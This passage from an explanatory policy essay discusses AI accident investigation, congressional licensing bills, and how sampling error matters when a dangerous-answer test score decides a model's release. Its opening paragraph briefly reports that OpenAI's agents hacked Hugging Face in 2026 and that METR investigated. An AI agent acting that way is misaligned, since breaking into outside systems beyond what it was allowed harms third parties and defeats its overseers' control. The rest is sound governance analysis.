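Accidents also give investigators a reason to enter a company without relying on its goodwill. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR looked into what the agents had done, but it had no right to demand anything. A statutory investigator could have required OpenAI's records, established which safeguards failed, and pointed out that the hack fell below California's threshold for reporting. In making that last point, the investigator would have been criticising a law, as the NTSB sometimes criticises aviation rules.

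Recommendations need more agreement on values than the other designs do. Everybody wants fewer plane crashes, so people rarely see an NTSB recommendation as partisan. A proposal to stop developers from releasing models that anyone can download would please people who worry about weapons and anger those who worry about a few companies controlling AI. An investigator of AI accidents could credibly recommend keeping test agents off the open internet, but it would have much less authority to recommend a limit on the size of models.

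The design also does not protect the body that uses it. The NTSB lost its vice-chair in 2025. The Office of Net Assessment was ordered closed the same year. A statute protected the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from that kind of order, but not from staff cuts.

### When a test result decides a release

All four designs leave the decision to somebody else. Several proposals in Congress would give the tests legal consequences. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare it with the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a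 patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

When the chemistry test result was only information, the testers could publish both the strict count of 4 dangerous answers and the cautious count of 9, and let readers choose. If a law forbade the release of any model that gives more than 5 dangerous answers in 100, the model would pass on the strict count and fail on the cautious one, so somebody would have to decide which is official. If the law didn't specify which count to use, the company's right to sell its product would depend on how the grader judged vague answers.

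Chance also matters more when a test decides whether a model gets a licence. If the limit is 5% dangerous answers, a model with a true rate of 4% would still give 6 or more in a 100-question test about 21% of the time, and the regulator would wrongly refuse it. A model with a true rate of 7% would give 5 or fewer about 29% of the time and be wrongly approved. With 1,000 questions, the chance of wrongly refusing the first model falls to about 5%, and the chance of wrongly approving the second falls to under 1%. A wide margin of error is a caveat in an ordinary report, but under a licensing law the number of questions affects how often the regulator blocks a lawful product or releases a dangerous one. This is Douglas's point about significance levels, applied to licensing.

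Once a bad score can stop a launch, a developer can no longer ignore it, and has reason to challenge the questions, the grading and the tester's qualifications in court and to reveal as little as possible. A tester who knows that a sixth dangerous answer will stop the launch is also under the kind of pressure that Kent thought no administrator could remove.

Lawmakers can keep much of the test descriptive if they settle the contestable choices beforehand. The rule could define a dangerous answer, fix the number of questions and the attackers' skill, and state what happens when a result is too close to call. A separate official would then apply the limit, and the developer could ask for a retest. This arrangement follows the three steps of an audit described by Stein and colleagues. Some judgement would remain, because attackers invent new methods after lawmakers have written the rule. Testers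 limited to the listed methods will approve models that amateurs can break.

A result can also gain this kind of force without a statute. The review that President Trump ordered in June was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues thought a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. For companies that find it unwise to launch before the review ends, the review works like a licence, but one without published criteria, written reasons or a right of appeal. In this respect the MONITOR Act could protect testers and developers better than the informal system does.

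Its prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.
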